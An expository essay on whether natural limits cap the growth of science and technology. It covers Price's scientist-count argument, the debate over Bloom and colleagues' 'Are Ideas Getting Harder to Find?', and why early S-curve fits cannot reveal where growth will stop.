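# Natural limits to the growth of knowledge: what trends can show and what they can rule out

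## What a limit to knowledge would be, and what it would have to show

Natural limits to the growth of knowledge are real or supposed bounds on how far science, invention and computing can go. The best-known numerical argument for such a limit comes from Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he argued that science could not keep growing at its usual pace for another hundred years because the world would run out of people to do it. Later writers have taken many kinds of slowing trends as signs of a limit, and some conclude that certain futures are impossible, especially an intelligence explosion (rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems).

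Price counted journals, papers and scientists back to the seventeenth century and found that their numbers grew exponentially, meaning by a constant percentage each year, so they doubled every 10 to 15 years however large they already were. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (De Solla Price, 1965), he also proposed a mechanism by which old papers lead to new ones. The average paper is cited about once a year and a new paper cites about 12 earlier ones, so each year adds roughly one new paper for every 12 that exist, or 8%. Nearly 300 years of this growth had made science almost a million times larger.

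By the early 1960s scientists and engineers made up a couple of percent of the American labour force, and research and development took about the same share of gross national product. Price estimated that science had already grown by five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that two more would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", and twice as much money as there was. Multiplying two percent of the labour force by a hundred gives two scientists for every worker, not for every person, but that is still impossible. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, or 66 to 100 years if each doubling takes 10 to 15 years, so Price put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away.

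The exponential therefore had to bend into an S-curve, in which growth speeds up, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Fruit flies in a bottle multiply this way, as The New York Review of Books explained in its June 1963 review of the book. The curve's inflection point is where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield, in their foreword to the 1986 edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, stress that Price's main point was the bend rather than the exponential growth before it. Price was sure that growth must slow but less sure that it had already begun to. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes him as writing that it was "just possible" that the past 250 years had been a kind of adolescence.

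### From the number of scientists to knowledge

If the number of scientists reached Price's ceiling and never rose again, scientists would still produce new results. If a million scientists each added one result a year, the stock of results would grow by a million a year as long as they kept working, and only its percentage growth would fall. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, also points out that the production of new knowledge would continue after the saturation Price forecast.

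A limit on the number of scientists implies a limit on knowledge only if researchers also find less and less each year, and the decline would have to be fairly steep. Yearly additions of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never total more than 2. Additions of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink toward zero, but their total eventually passes any number. Whether researchers do find less for their effort, and how fast the yield falls, are empirical questions that can't be settled by counting scientists.

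Nobody can count knowledge directly, so people count a stand-in for it. Most studies of the growth of science have used publications, according to *Growth rates of modern science* (2020), which mentions the number of researchers as an alternative. The choice matters because the two measures have grown at different rates. Tijssen and colleagues find that papers in the Web of Science, a large index of journals, grew by 5.5% a year between 2000 and 2021, doubling about every 13 years, which is within Price's range. Over the same period, the number of university researchers in the 47 countries they cover only doubled. Papers per researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3 a year, but have been flat since 2015.

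The physicist David Goodstein concluded from a different series, the number of physics doctorates awarded by American universities, that exponential growth was over for science as a whole. *The Big Crunch* (Goodstein, 1994) reports that this number rose from about 10 a year around 1900 to about 1,000 a year by 1970, then stayed near 1,000. His other main evidence is weaker. Price's curve, extended, reaches a million journals by the year 2000, and Goodstein compared this with the 40,000 that existed when he spoke. Part of the gap arises because the curve counts every journal ever founded, including those that had stopped publishing. Price himself had pointed out that most journals that have published only an issue or two never publish again.

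Price also distinguished his counts from knowledge. He conjectured that the stature of a field grows with the logarithm of its head-count, roughly as sensation does with a physical stimulus, so that going from 100 papers to 200 is about as big a step as going from one to two. Three centuries of doubling would then amount to a steady, linear rise in stature. If the logarithm is the right measure, a million scientists adding a million results a year would increase the stature of science ever more slowly, but without ever reaching a ceiling.

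### Four things that people call a limit

A physical limit is a bound derived from the laws of physics. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) has a plain example: a civilisation that stays on Earth and lives on sunlight cannot use more power than the sunlight the planet intercepts. If demand starts at $D_0$ and grows at a steady rate $r$, it reaches the intercepted power $S$ after

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{S}{D_0}$$

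years. Because of the logarithm, even a large error in the bound shifts the date rather little. At growth of 2% a year, ten times as much sunlight would postpone the collision by only 115 years. What the bound forbids is narrow, though: endless growth in the use of energy, on this planet, from this source. It leaves open how much anyone can learn with the energy available.

An economic limit is the point beyond which further progress is possible but costs more than anyone will pay. Price also described a limit of this kind, estimating that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the number of all scientists, while the cost of research grows as the square of the total. Tripling the number of good scientists would therefore take nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. If research spending started at 2% of gross national product, it would rise to 1.6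 times the country's entire output. Price's own figure, quoted in The New York Review of Books, was more than double. Unlike a physical limit, this one would move if the country grew richer or someone found a cheaper way to do research.

A trend can also flatten because the measure has reached its maximum. A child who takes the same twenty-word spelling test every month will eventually score twenty, and the graph will then stay flat even if the child keeps learning. Other measures are flat from the start. De Solla Price said that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. If the number of scientists doubles about three times in a scientist's life, the living make up about seven eighths of the total for as long as the doubling continues. A graph of that percentage alone would be a horizontal line and would not show how fast the number of scientists was growing.

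Finally, people say "limit" when they mean a slowdown, in which the growth rate falls but there is no ceiling. A library that owns 10,000 books and buys 1,000 a year grows by 10% in the first year. When it owns 100,000, the same 1,000 books add only 1%, but the collection is still growing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws the same distinction for machine intelligence. A cap on the amount gained per year makes growth approach a sloping straight line, and a cap on the percentage gained per year makes faster-than-exponential growth approach an ordinary exponential. In the second case, the quantity keeps doubling even though its growth has met a limit.

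### From a slowing trend to an impossible future

An endpoint is a specified future state that a forecast says will or will not come about, such as an intelligence explosion, a completed science, or Price's country with two scientists per head. To rule out an endpoint is to show that it cannot occur, or cannot occur by a stated date. The argument that tries to get there from a slowing trend has four steps:

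1. A measured series is slowing.
2. The slowdown leads to a ceiling.
3. The ceiling applies to the quantity that the endpoint depends on, and not only to the proxy.
4. The ceiling lies below the level that the endpoint requires.

An argument of this kind rules something out only if all four steps hold, but people who make it tend to concentrate on showing that the series is slowing. Even the slowdown can be less certain than it looks, since counts of American physics doctorates and of the world's papers lead to opposite conclusions about whether growth slowed over the same decades.

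A ceiling is harder to show than a slowdown. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend fit a curve to past data and extend it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of such methods, notes that success depends on picking a suitable curve. An S-curve has a ceiling by construction, so anyone who fits one will find a ceiling, whether or not a real limit exists. Price knew that real curves can depart from this shape near the bend. Some fluctuate wildly, as mineral output does. Others "escalate", meaning that conditions change and a new phase of growth starts from the level where the old one stalled. His example was the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages. *Big and Small* (2010) likewise lists, among the outcomes Price foresaw, a reorganisation or a change in technology that sets off new exponential growth. If growth later passes a level,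 that level was never a ceiling in the strict sense, however flat the curve looked at the time.

Finally, someone who has proved that a limit exists still has to show that it is low enough to matter. Human height has a limit, for example, but basketball teams can still find players who are tall enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several places where an AI system's rise in intelligence might end: the limits of intelligence itself, the limits of the best possible silicon chip (which may lie far below what physics allows), or an earlier stall caused by shortcomings of the AI that started the process. These limits could be at very different levels.

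Price's head-count is a good test case because it rules out one forecast but not another. It rules out the forecast that scientists will outnumber people, since the size of the population directly limits the quantity being forecast, with no proxy involved. The forecast would fail even if the number of scientists were still soaring, because a bound that comes from counting or from physics does not need a slowing trend to support it. The same ceiling does not rule out the forecast that people will still be making discoveries in a thousand years, because discovery does not require the number of scientists to grow.

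Most real cases are less clean, and the conclusion should usually be a probability. Suppose that someone is 80% confident in each of the four steps, given the ones before it. They should then be about 41% confident that the ceiling blocks the endpoint. A forecaster who had ignored the slowdown should lower the odds of the endpoint, but 41% is far from enough to rule it out. The remaining 59% covers all the ways the argument could fail, and in those cases the endpoint may or may not arrive.

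How much the argument has to prove also depends on the date in the claim. Suppose the library owns 100,000 books in 2026 and keeps buying 1,000 a year. It will own 124,000 in 2050, so it cannot reach a million by then unless its budget changes, but it will reach a million after 900 years. To support "not by 2050", the second step only needs a level that the quantity will not pass before that year, and a tight budget or a shortage of trained people may be enough to set one. "Never" requires a bound that holds through every later change of budget, method and technology, and economic limits rarely look that durable.

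Price's 1965 forecast was a dated one. He thought that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling short of the old trend since about 1950. He reasoned that an S-curve takes about three doubling periods to go from free growth to saturation, whatever the size or nature of the ceiling. He therefore expected the virtual breakdown of growth 30 to 45 years after 1950, between 1980 and 1995. He confined this forecast to the most developed countries and expected growth elsewhere to keep world science doubling at its usual rate. To claim that the most developed countries could never return to the old pace, he would have had to identify what was limiting their growth and explain why that limit was permanent.

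## Falling returns to research

If researchers find less and less for the same effort, a limit on the number of researchers might become a limit on knowledge. The best-known attempt to measure whether returns are falling is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They concluded that ideas were getting harder to find everywhere they looked. Their most quoted figure is that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

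Many models of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers can keep technology improving by a constant percentage every year, forever, and that twice as many researchers would double the percentage. Economists have tested this by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the research effort spent on it, which they call research productivity. If the assumption is right, research productivity should stay flat.

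In their 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending on research and development by the average income of university-educated men, which gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired. If a firm spends $50 million in a year when male graduates earn $50,000 on average, its effort is 1,000 researchers, even if half of the money went on equipment. The method also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as employers pay them less.

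### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

For the American economy as a whole, the measure of technology is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Its growth has been fairly stable since the 1930s, or has slowed a little, while research effort has risen 23-fold. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Research productivity has fallen by a little over 5% a year on average, which means it halves about every 13 years. To keep growing at the same rate, the country has to double its research effort over the same period.

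Economists who defended the old assumption argued that figures like these might reflect a growing number of products in a bigger economy. Each product could have the same number of researchers as before, and research on it could be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues checked this by studying individual technologies.

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown about 35% a year, a pattern known as Moore's law. Economists added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, and found that research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because the growth rate of transistor counts held steady, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. The estimate depends on which spending is counted. The fall is 8-fold if they count only the share of each firm's research that its patents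 suggest was about semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broader count. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research.

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and its productivity fell even more, 52-fold, because yield growth also slowed. When research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, the fall for corn is 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year. An essay published by the OECD mentions other evidence that progress in American agriculture has slowed, and that a changing climate or more pests can't easily explain the slowdown.

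In medicine, the economists first used the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year, which shows little trend. Drug companies' research effort grew 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Their research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving it down 5-fold by 2014. The economists also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from cancer and heart disease, and divided these by the number of publications or clinical trials about each disease. (Publications measure effort here, whereas Price used them to measure what science produces.) Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Research productivity for cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder to find.

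Finally, they looked at publicly listed American companies, using growth in sales, market value and employment as rough signs of new ideas. Research productivity fell by around 10% a year on average, and fell in more than 85% of the firms. The published article adds manufacturing firms from the US Census, where the fall is about 8% a year. According to Bui's (2025) lecture slides on the article, it is still 6% when effort is measured by directly counting scientists, with no adjustment for wages.

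### Is an idea a percentage or a number?

In September 2021, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues published a critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They mainly object to the paper's definition of an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, each researcher was about 64,000 times more productive in 2014 than in 1971, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster with only 18 times as many researchers. The same data therefore show ideas getting either much harder or much easier to find, depending on the definition. *Should-Read*, a short note from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, similarly questions why the percentage should be the benchmark.

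The economists had seen this problem and conceded in their working paper that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Guzey and colleagues also point out that the unit changes between cases. The economists count years gained for medicine because life expectancy rises in a straight line, but they use percentages for crop yields, which also rise in a straight line. If researchers choose the unit that makes past progress look steady, output is constant by construction and measured productivity must fall whenever effort rises. This objection seems right, and it means the figures for medicine and chips don't measure the same thing.

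In a reply printed with the critique, the economists say that ideas have no natural unit and that their claim is about exponential growth. If it takes exponentially more research to keep yields rising in a straight line, they argue, then exponential growth is certainly getting harder. This answers the objection to the narrower claim in the alternative title, but not to the broader claim that people usually take from the paper.

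Guzey and colleagues also criticize total factor productivity, the measure used for the whole economy. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled. They conclude that total factor productivity is a very poor measure of innovation, especially now that so much innovation reaches people as free internet services.

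This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 41, but only an enormous error would reverse the trend. Bui relays the published article's argument that if effort doubles every 10 to 15 years, the true growth rate must double just as often for research productivity to stay constant. If growth was 1.5% a year in the 1930s, then with 23 times the effort it would now have to be about 35% a year. Economic statistics may well omit much of what the internet is worth to people, but they're unlikely to omit enough to hide growth that fast.

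For chips, the critics show that four adjustments could turn the 18-fold rise in researchers into a fall. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors cuts the rise to 8-fold, which matches the economists' own narrow measure. If half of the remaining work was about other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells, the rise is 4-fold. If the best engineers left for software, the average researcher might have a quarter as many ideas, which would cancel the remaining rise. And if old, bureaucratic firms make it twice as hard to get an idea into production, the adjusted number of researchers has fallen, which would mean ideas have become easier to find. The wage adjustment is meant to account for talent, but pay varies much less than ability does. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for male graduates.

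The last three adjustments are suppositions, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the number of researchers needed has stayed constant. The economists make the same point in their reply, asking whether anyone believes that keeping Moore's law going took no more researchers of equal quality in 2005 than in 1975. Returns have most likely fallen, but by an uncertain amount.

The case studies also have a selection problem, because a technology needs decades of good data to become one. Most of them therefore cover mature technologies, and Bui asks whether research productivity might be rising in newer fields such as gene editing. Economy-wide figures include new fields in principle, but only to the extent that those fields affect measured total factor productivity.

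The cause of falling returns matters too, because a natural limit and bad management can produce the same trend. *Eroom's law strikes again*, an essay on chip research, attributes falling returns mostly to the difficulty of improving a technology that is already very complex. Bui lists other possible causes, including slower regulatory approval and firms that do research to keep out competitors rather than to invent. A change of policy could reverse these other causes.

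### Why falling returns don't imply a ceiling

Suppose that the fall is real and that it happens because each advance makes the next one harder. Bloom and colleagues describe this with a formula from earlier work by Jones and others:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A$ is the amount added to it per year, $S$ is the number of researchers, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the growth rate. The number $\beta$ describes how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. If $\beta$ is zero, research never gets harder, which is the old assumption. If $\beta$ is 1, research productivity halves each time $A$ doubles.

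To find out whether this leads to a ceiling, hold the number of researchers constant. Multiplying both sides by $A^{\beta}$ gives $A^{\beta-1}\dot A = \alpha S$, which means that $A^{\beta}$ rises by the same amount, $\beta\alpha S$, every year. Starting from $A_0$, the level after $t$ years is

$$A(t) = \left(A_0^{\beta} + \beta\alpha S\,t\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The quantity in brackets grows linearly forever, so $A$ eventually passes any level, however large $\beta$ is. In the long run, $A$ grows as $t^{1/\beta}$, and its growth rate falls towards zero.

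Going from $A$ to $2A$ takes $(2^{\beta}-1)A^{\beta}/(\beta\alpha S)$ years. The next doubling starts from $2A$, so it takes $2^{\beta}$ times as long.

The working paper estimates $\beta$ by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips this is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the whole economy the paper's table gives 3.4. Research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the economy, but it has fallen much less relative to the progress made. The economists explain that it fell fast for chips because the industry expanded its research so quickly and made so much progress. So a steep fall over time isn't a sign that a technology is close to its limit.

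With $\beta$ at 0.2, each doubling takes only 15% longer than the one before. If the chip industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the formula implies that chips in 2014 would have had about 1,000 times as many transistors as in 1971. They actually had about three million times as many, because the number doubled every two years. The 18-fold rise in effort made a huge difference, but a thousandfold improvement from a fixed number of researchers would not suggest that ideas were running out.

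The economy is a very different case, because with $\beta$ at 3.4, each doubling takes 10.6 times as long as the one before. Starting from growth of 1.5% a year, and with research effort frozen, the first doubling of total factor productivity would take about 190 years and the second nearly 2,000. At a steady 1.5%, every doubling would take 46 years. Even a forecast that productivity will triple within 500 years would fail under these assumptions, since tripling would take about 800 years, but it wouldn't follow that productivity will never triple.

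These dates depend heavily on $\beta$, which economists can't estimate precisely. If $\beta$ were 2 for the whole economy, each doubling would take 4 times as long as the last instead of 10.6 times. But there is no ceiling for any value of $\beta$.

The value of $\beta$ also matters to the argument about units. The formula implies that each researcher adds an amount proportional to $A^{1-\beta}$ per year. When $\beta$ is below 1, as it is for chips, this amount grows as the technology advances, even while the percentage it represents shrinks, so researchers can become less productive by the economists' measure and far more productive by the critics'. When $\beta$ is above 1, as it is for the whole economy, each researcher adds less by either measure.

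The 13-year halving of research productivity comes from a period in which research effort was growing by 4.3% a year, and there is no reason to expect it to persist if effort stops growing. If research gets harder because people have already made the easier discoveries, then slower progress also means that it gets harder more slowly. The halving would imply a ceiling if it continued every 13 years regardless of what anyone discovered. With constant effort, the economy's growth rate would then halve every 13 years too, and growth that started at 1.5% a year would add up to a total gain of only about 33%, however long research continued.

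### A finite stock of ideas

None of this rules out a ceiling. The formula has no ceiling because of its shape, but the real supply of ideas may have a different shape. Suppose a field contains only 1,100 ideas, of which people already know 100. If a fixed team finds 1% of the remaining ideas each year, it finds 10 in the first year and slightly fewer each year after that, and the total known can never exceed 1,100.

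In a field with an endless supply of ideas, by contrast, a team of the same size finds 10 every year. This is the formula above with $\beta$ equal to 1. Since neither team changes size, research productivity is proportional to the percentage growth in the number of known ideas.

| Year | Endless supply: ideas known | Endless supply: growth per year | Finite supply: ideas known | Finite supply: growth per year |
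|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 200 | 5.0% | 196 | 4.6% |
| 20 | 300 | 3.3% | 282 | 2.9% |
| 50 | 600 | 1.7% | 495 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1,100 | 0.9% | 734 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 5,100 | 0.2% | 1,093 | 0.006% |

After 20 years, research productivity has fallen by 67% in the endless field and by 71% in the finite one. An economist who could measure productivity only to within a few percentage points couldn't tell which field was which, even though the endless field will pass 5,000 ideas and the finite one will never get beyond 1,100.

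A steeper fall in research productivity doesn't show whether the supply of ideas is finite either. In the finite field, productivity falls by a factor of 2.2 as the number of known ideas goes from 100 to 200. In a field with an endless supply and $\beta$ at 3.4, it falls by a factor of 10.6 over the same range, so the endless field looks far closer to exhaustion.

Bloom and colleagues' finding is equally compatible with a ceiling on technology and with endless growth. Choosing between the two would require either data from late enough for the growth curves for the two cases to separate, or a reason from outside the data to think that the stock of ideas is finite.

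### If the number of researchers stops growing

For most of the past century, growing research effort has made up for falling returns. In the formula, steady growth requires a growing number of researchers, and the growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of research effort divided by $\beta$. With effort growing at 4.3% a year and $\beta$ at 3.4, technology grows at 1.3% a year, close to the American economy's actual rate. Bloom and colleagues compare this need for more and more researchers to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

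As Price argued, the number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever. If research effort levelled off today, the growth of total factor productivity would gradually fade. On the same assumptions as before, productivity after a century would be about 1.7 times its current level, instead of about 4.5 times. A second century would raise it by another 20% or so. Incomes could still rise a little faster than this for a while if people also invested in more machines and buildings.

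A shrinking number of researchers would be worse, and in that case the formula does produce a ceiling. If research effort falls by 1% every year, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's level. Total factor productivity would therefore approach a ceiling about 70% above today's level. For chips, where the number of transistors now grows by 35% a year, the same decline in research would set a ceiling about 33,000 times the present number, provided that nothing else stopped progress first. The same decline in effort can thus set a very low or an extremely high ceiling, depending on $\beta$.

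The limit in these examples comes from a shortage of researchers, while plenty of ideas remain to be found, so adding researchers would move it. Jones, writing separately about the future of growth, notes that countries such as China and India, and groups such as women, have many potential inventors who have never had the chance to do research. Jones also mentions that automation and artificial intelligence could replace people in producing ideas, in which case growth might speed up.

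A one-time increase in the number of researchers would save a great deal of time, but it wouldn't restore steady exponential growth. In the formula, ten times as many researchers reach any given level of technology in a tenth of the time, so the first doubling of total factor productivity would take about 19 years instead of 190, and the second about 200 instead of 2,000.

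## Why early data do not reveal where growth will stop

Research productivity can fall in almost the same way for decades whether the supply of ideas is finite or endless. Many forecasters nonetheless try to estimate ceilings from growth data, usually by fitting a logistic curve, the most common kind of S-curve, and reading off the level at which it flattens. This can work once growth has clearly passed its peak, but before then the estimate depends mostly on the forecaster's assumptions.

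### The logistic equation

The logistic curve comes from the equation

$$y'(t) = k\left(1 - \frac{y(t)}{L}\right)y(t)$$

Here $y$ is the growing quantity and $y'$ is the amount added to it per year. $L$ is the ceiling, and $k$ is the percentage growth that the quantity would have if the ceiling were infinitely far away. The solution is

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

The third parameter, $t_0$, is the date of the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half its ceiling.

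The bracket in the first equation is the damping term, which slows growth as the quantity approaches $L$. If $k$ is 10% and the ceiling is 1,000, the quantity grows by 9.9% a year when it stands at 10, by 9% at 100 and by 5% at 500. Percentage growth therefore falls in a straight line from the start as the quantity rises, and reaches zero at the ceiling. The amount added per year, by contrast, rises from 9 when the quantity is 100 to 25 at 500, then falls back to 9 at 900. Falling percentage growth therefore does not show that a series has passed its inflection point.

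Because the curve has three parameters, three exact measurements are enough to find all of them. For three equally spaced values $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, the ceiling is

$$L = \frac{y_2^2\,(y_1 + y_3) - 2y_1y_2y_3}{y_2^2 - y_1y_3}$$

Suppose that the fruit flies in a bottle follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000, and that someone counts 10 flies on the first day, 20 on the second and 39 on the third. The formula gives a ceiling of 400. The curve passes through 19.8 on the second day and 38.8 on the third, so rounding to whole flies lowered the estimate from 1,000 to 400. If the observer misses one fly on the third day and counts 38, the estimate drops to 200. If the observer counts 40, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no ceiling, because 10, 20 and 40 fit exponential growth exactly. Whenever growth is nearly exponential, the denominator is the difference between two nearly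 equal numbers, so small errors in the counts change it greatly.

Later counts give a much better estimate of the ceiling. On the seventh, ninth and eleventh days, the same bottle holds 393, 721 and 912 flies, which gives an estimate of 1,001. An error of 2.5% in the last count, about the same proportion as one fly in 40, changes the estimate by only about 5%.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that the same thing happens in more realistic fits. (A sigmoid is an S-curve.) It cites an analysis of a growth model in which early data were sensitive to the initial growth rate $k$ but largely insensitive to the ceiling $L$. After the inflection point, the data became good for estimating $L$ and poor for estimating $k$. Before then, many combinations of ceiling and inflection date fit the data about equally well, because a higher ceiling and a later inflection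 point nearly cancel out.

### Different ceilings, identical data

More precise measurements would solve the problem of the flies, but they wouldn't help if the damping starts late. Sandberg and colleagues replace the logistic damping with a general function $H$, so that the equation becomes $y' = k\,H(y)\,y$. Any $H$ that starts at 1 and declines to zero at the ceiling will stop growth there, and one of their examples is

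$$H(y) = \min\left(1,\; 2 - \frac{2y}{L}\right)$$

With this damping function, growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and then it slows to a stop. The curves for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the quantity reaches 0.25, when the one with the lowest ceiling starts to bend. The curve with a ceiling of 1 starts to bend at 0.5, and those with ceilings of 2 and 5 stay together until 1.

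A forecaster whose data stop at 0.2 cannot tell which of these curves the quantity follows, even with infinitely many perfect measurements. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. In this family of curves, the ceiling is not identifiable from data below the halfway point.

The sudden onset of damping may look contrived, but there is usually no reason to believe that a real process follows a logistic curve exactly. If it did, three exact points would be enough to identify the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues also simulate epidemics in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. They choose two quite different sets of immunity levels and incubation periods for the groups, and the resulting outbreaks match for 18 days before diverging sharply. The same could happen with a new technology if its first buyers are enthusiasts, because their purchases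 reveal little about what everyone else will do.

Assuming that growth follows a logistic curve makes the ceiling identifiable, but only because the assumption supplies information missing from the data. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". The Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, has its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic curve. If a series passes its inflection point at a level of 500, a logistic curve implies a ceiling of 1,000 and a Gompertz curve implies about 1,360.

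Choosing the curve that best fits the data is not a reliable way to predict where growth will stop. In 1998 the forecasting researchers Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam tested this approach on simulated data whose true process they knew. Sandberg and colleagues quote their conclusion that measures of fit alone are an inadequate guide to the right model, because a time series doesn't contain enough evidence to identify it.

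A more flexible curve can reduce the bias caused by choosing the wrong shape, but it can also make individual estimates less precise. *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology* (2026) measures both effects in simulations of plant growth, though for estimates of dates rather than ceilings. In one case where the ordinary logistic curve had the wrong shape, fitting it misdated an early stage of growth by 15 days on average. Letting the shape vary cut this average bias to about 5 days but raised the typical size of an error from 16 days to 22.

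A logistic curve, like any S-curve, has a built-in ceiling. In the earlier example of an endless field of ideas, growth falls from 10% at 100 known ideas to 5% at 200. In a logistic curve, percentage growth falls in a straight line as the number of known ideas rises, and a line through these two points reaches zero at 300 ideas. A logistic fit to the first ten years would therefore put a ceiling of 300 on a field that goes on to produce thousands of ideas. In the finite field, which has 1,100 ideas, the same method gives a ceiling of about 280. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) proposes a way to describe slowing growth without assuming a ceiling.

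### How much can five noisy points tell?

Sandberg and colleagues also test how well a ceiling can be estimated when the process is logistic. They take a curve with $k = 1$, a ceiling of $L = 1$ and an inflection point at $t_0 = 0$, and sample it at five equally spaced times before the inflection point, adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then estimate the parameters by Bayesian updating, which adjusts a prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing the data) in light of the five points. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling is 0.88 when $k$ is unknown and 1.04 when they supply its true value.

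Both averages are close to 1, but that can't show that the method inferred anything about the ceiling from the data. The prior was uniform, treating every ceiling from 0 to 2 as equally likely and anything higher as impossible, so its average was already exactly 1. A forecaster who ignored the data and gave that average would have been exactly right every time.

The five points contain very little information about the ceiling. The table compares the true curve with an exponential that has the same $k$ but no ceiling.

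| Time | True curve, ceiling of 1 | Exponential, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.037 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.102 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.277 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 41 |

At the five sampled times, the two curves differ by less than 0.02, well below the typical error of 0.05. Three of the five true values are also smaller than that error. After the sampling stops, the curves separate quickly, and by time 4 the exponential is about 40 times higher.

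Most of the accuracy in this experiment therefore probably comes from the prior. A prior from 0 to 10 would have had an average of 5. The data points can rule out very low ceilings, but they barely distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 10, so with $k$ known the average estimate would have been closer to 5 than to 1.

Sandberg and colleagues use the experiment to argue that knowing the underlying dynamics, in this case the growth rate, improves the estimate. That may well be true in general, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because an estimate that ignored the data would have beaten both of theirs. They also warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is much larger than the averages suggest. Correcting for the prior strengthens their main argument, because it makes early fits look even less informative.

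### The best case for the method

The most systematic defence of S-curve forecasting is *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, by Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis (1994). They generated data along logistic curves, added random errors, and fitted some 35,000 curves to see how well they could recover the originals, varying the size of the errors and how much of the curve the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one.

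The sources differ on how often this holds. The study's abstract gives a confidence level of 90%, and the blog post *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021) quotes the phrase "nine times out of ten" from Modis's 1992 book. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives 95%. The 90% figure is safer because both the abstract and the book give it. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 20% margin at 90% confidence is equivalent to a margin of about 24% at 95% confidence.

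An estimate within 20% is useful to a business that wants to know how many more units of a product it can sell, and the estimate improves as the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) uses the tables from the 1994 study to attach errors to several forecasts. For American oil from conventional wells, where the data covered 85% of the fitted curve, the ceiling was uncertain by 2.8% at 95% confidence. For oil from fracking, where the data covered 30% of the curve, the uncertainty was 30%.

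Debecker and Modis drew all of their data from logistic curves, so the error ranges in their tables show only how far random errors can throw off a forecast that uses the right kind of curve. They don't include the risk of choosing the wrong kind, which a forecaster usually also faces.

Using them is also circular, because nobody can know how much of the curve the data cover without knowing the ceiling. Modis takes the coverage from the fitted curve. Suppose a series has reached 500 and the fit gives a ceiling of 1,000. The data appear to cover half of the curve, and the rule of thumb gives a range of 800 to 1,200. If the true ceiling is 5,000, the data cover only a tenth of the curve and the rule does not apply. The further the fitted ceiling falls below the true one, the more complete the curve looks and the smaller the error the forecaster will report.

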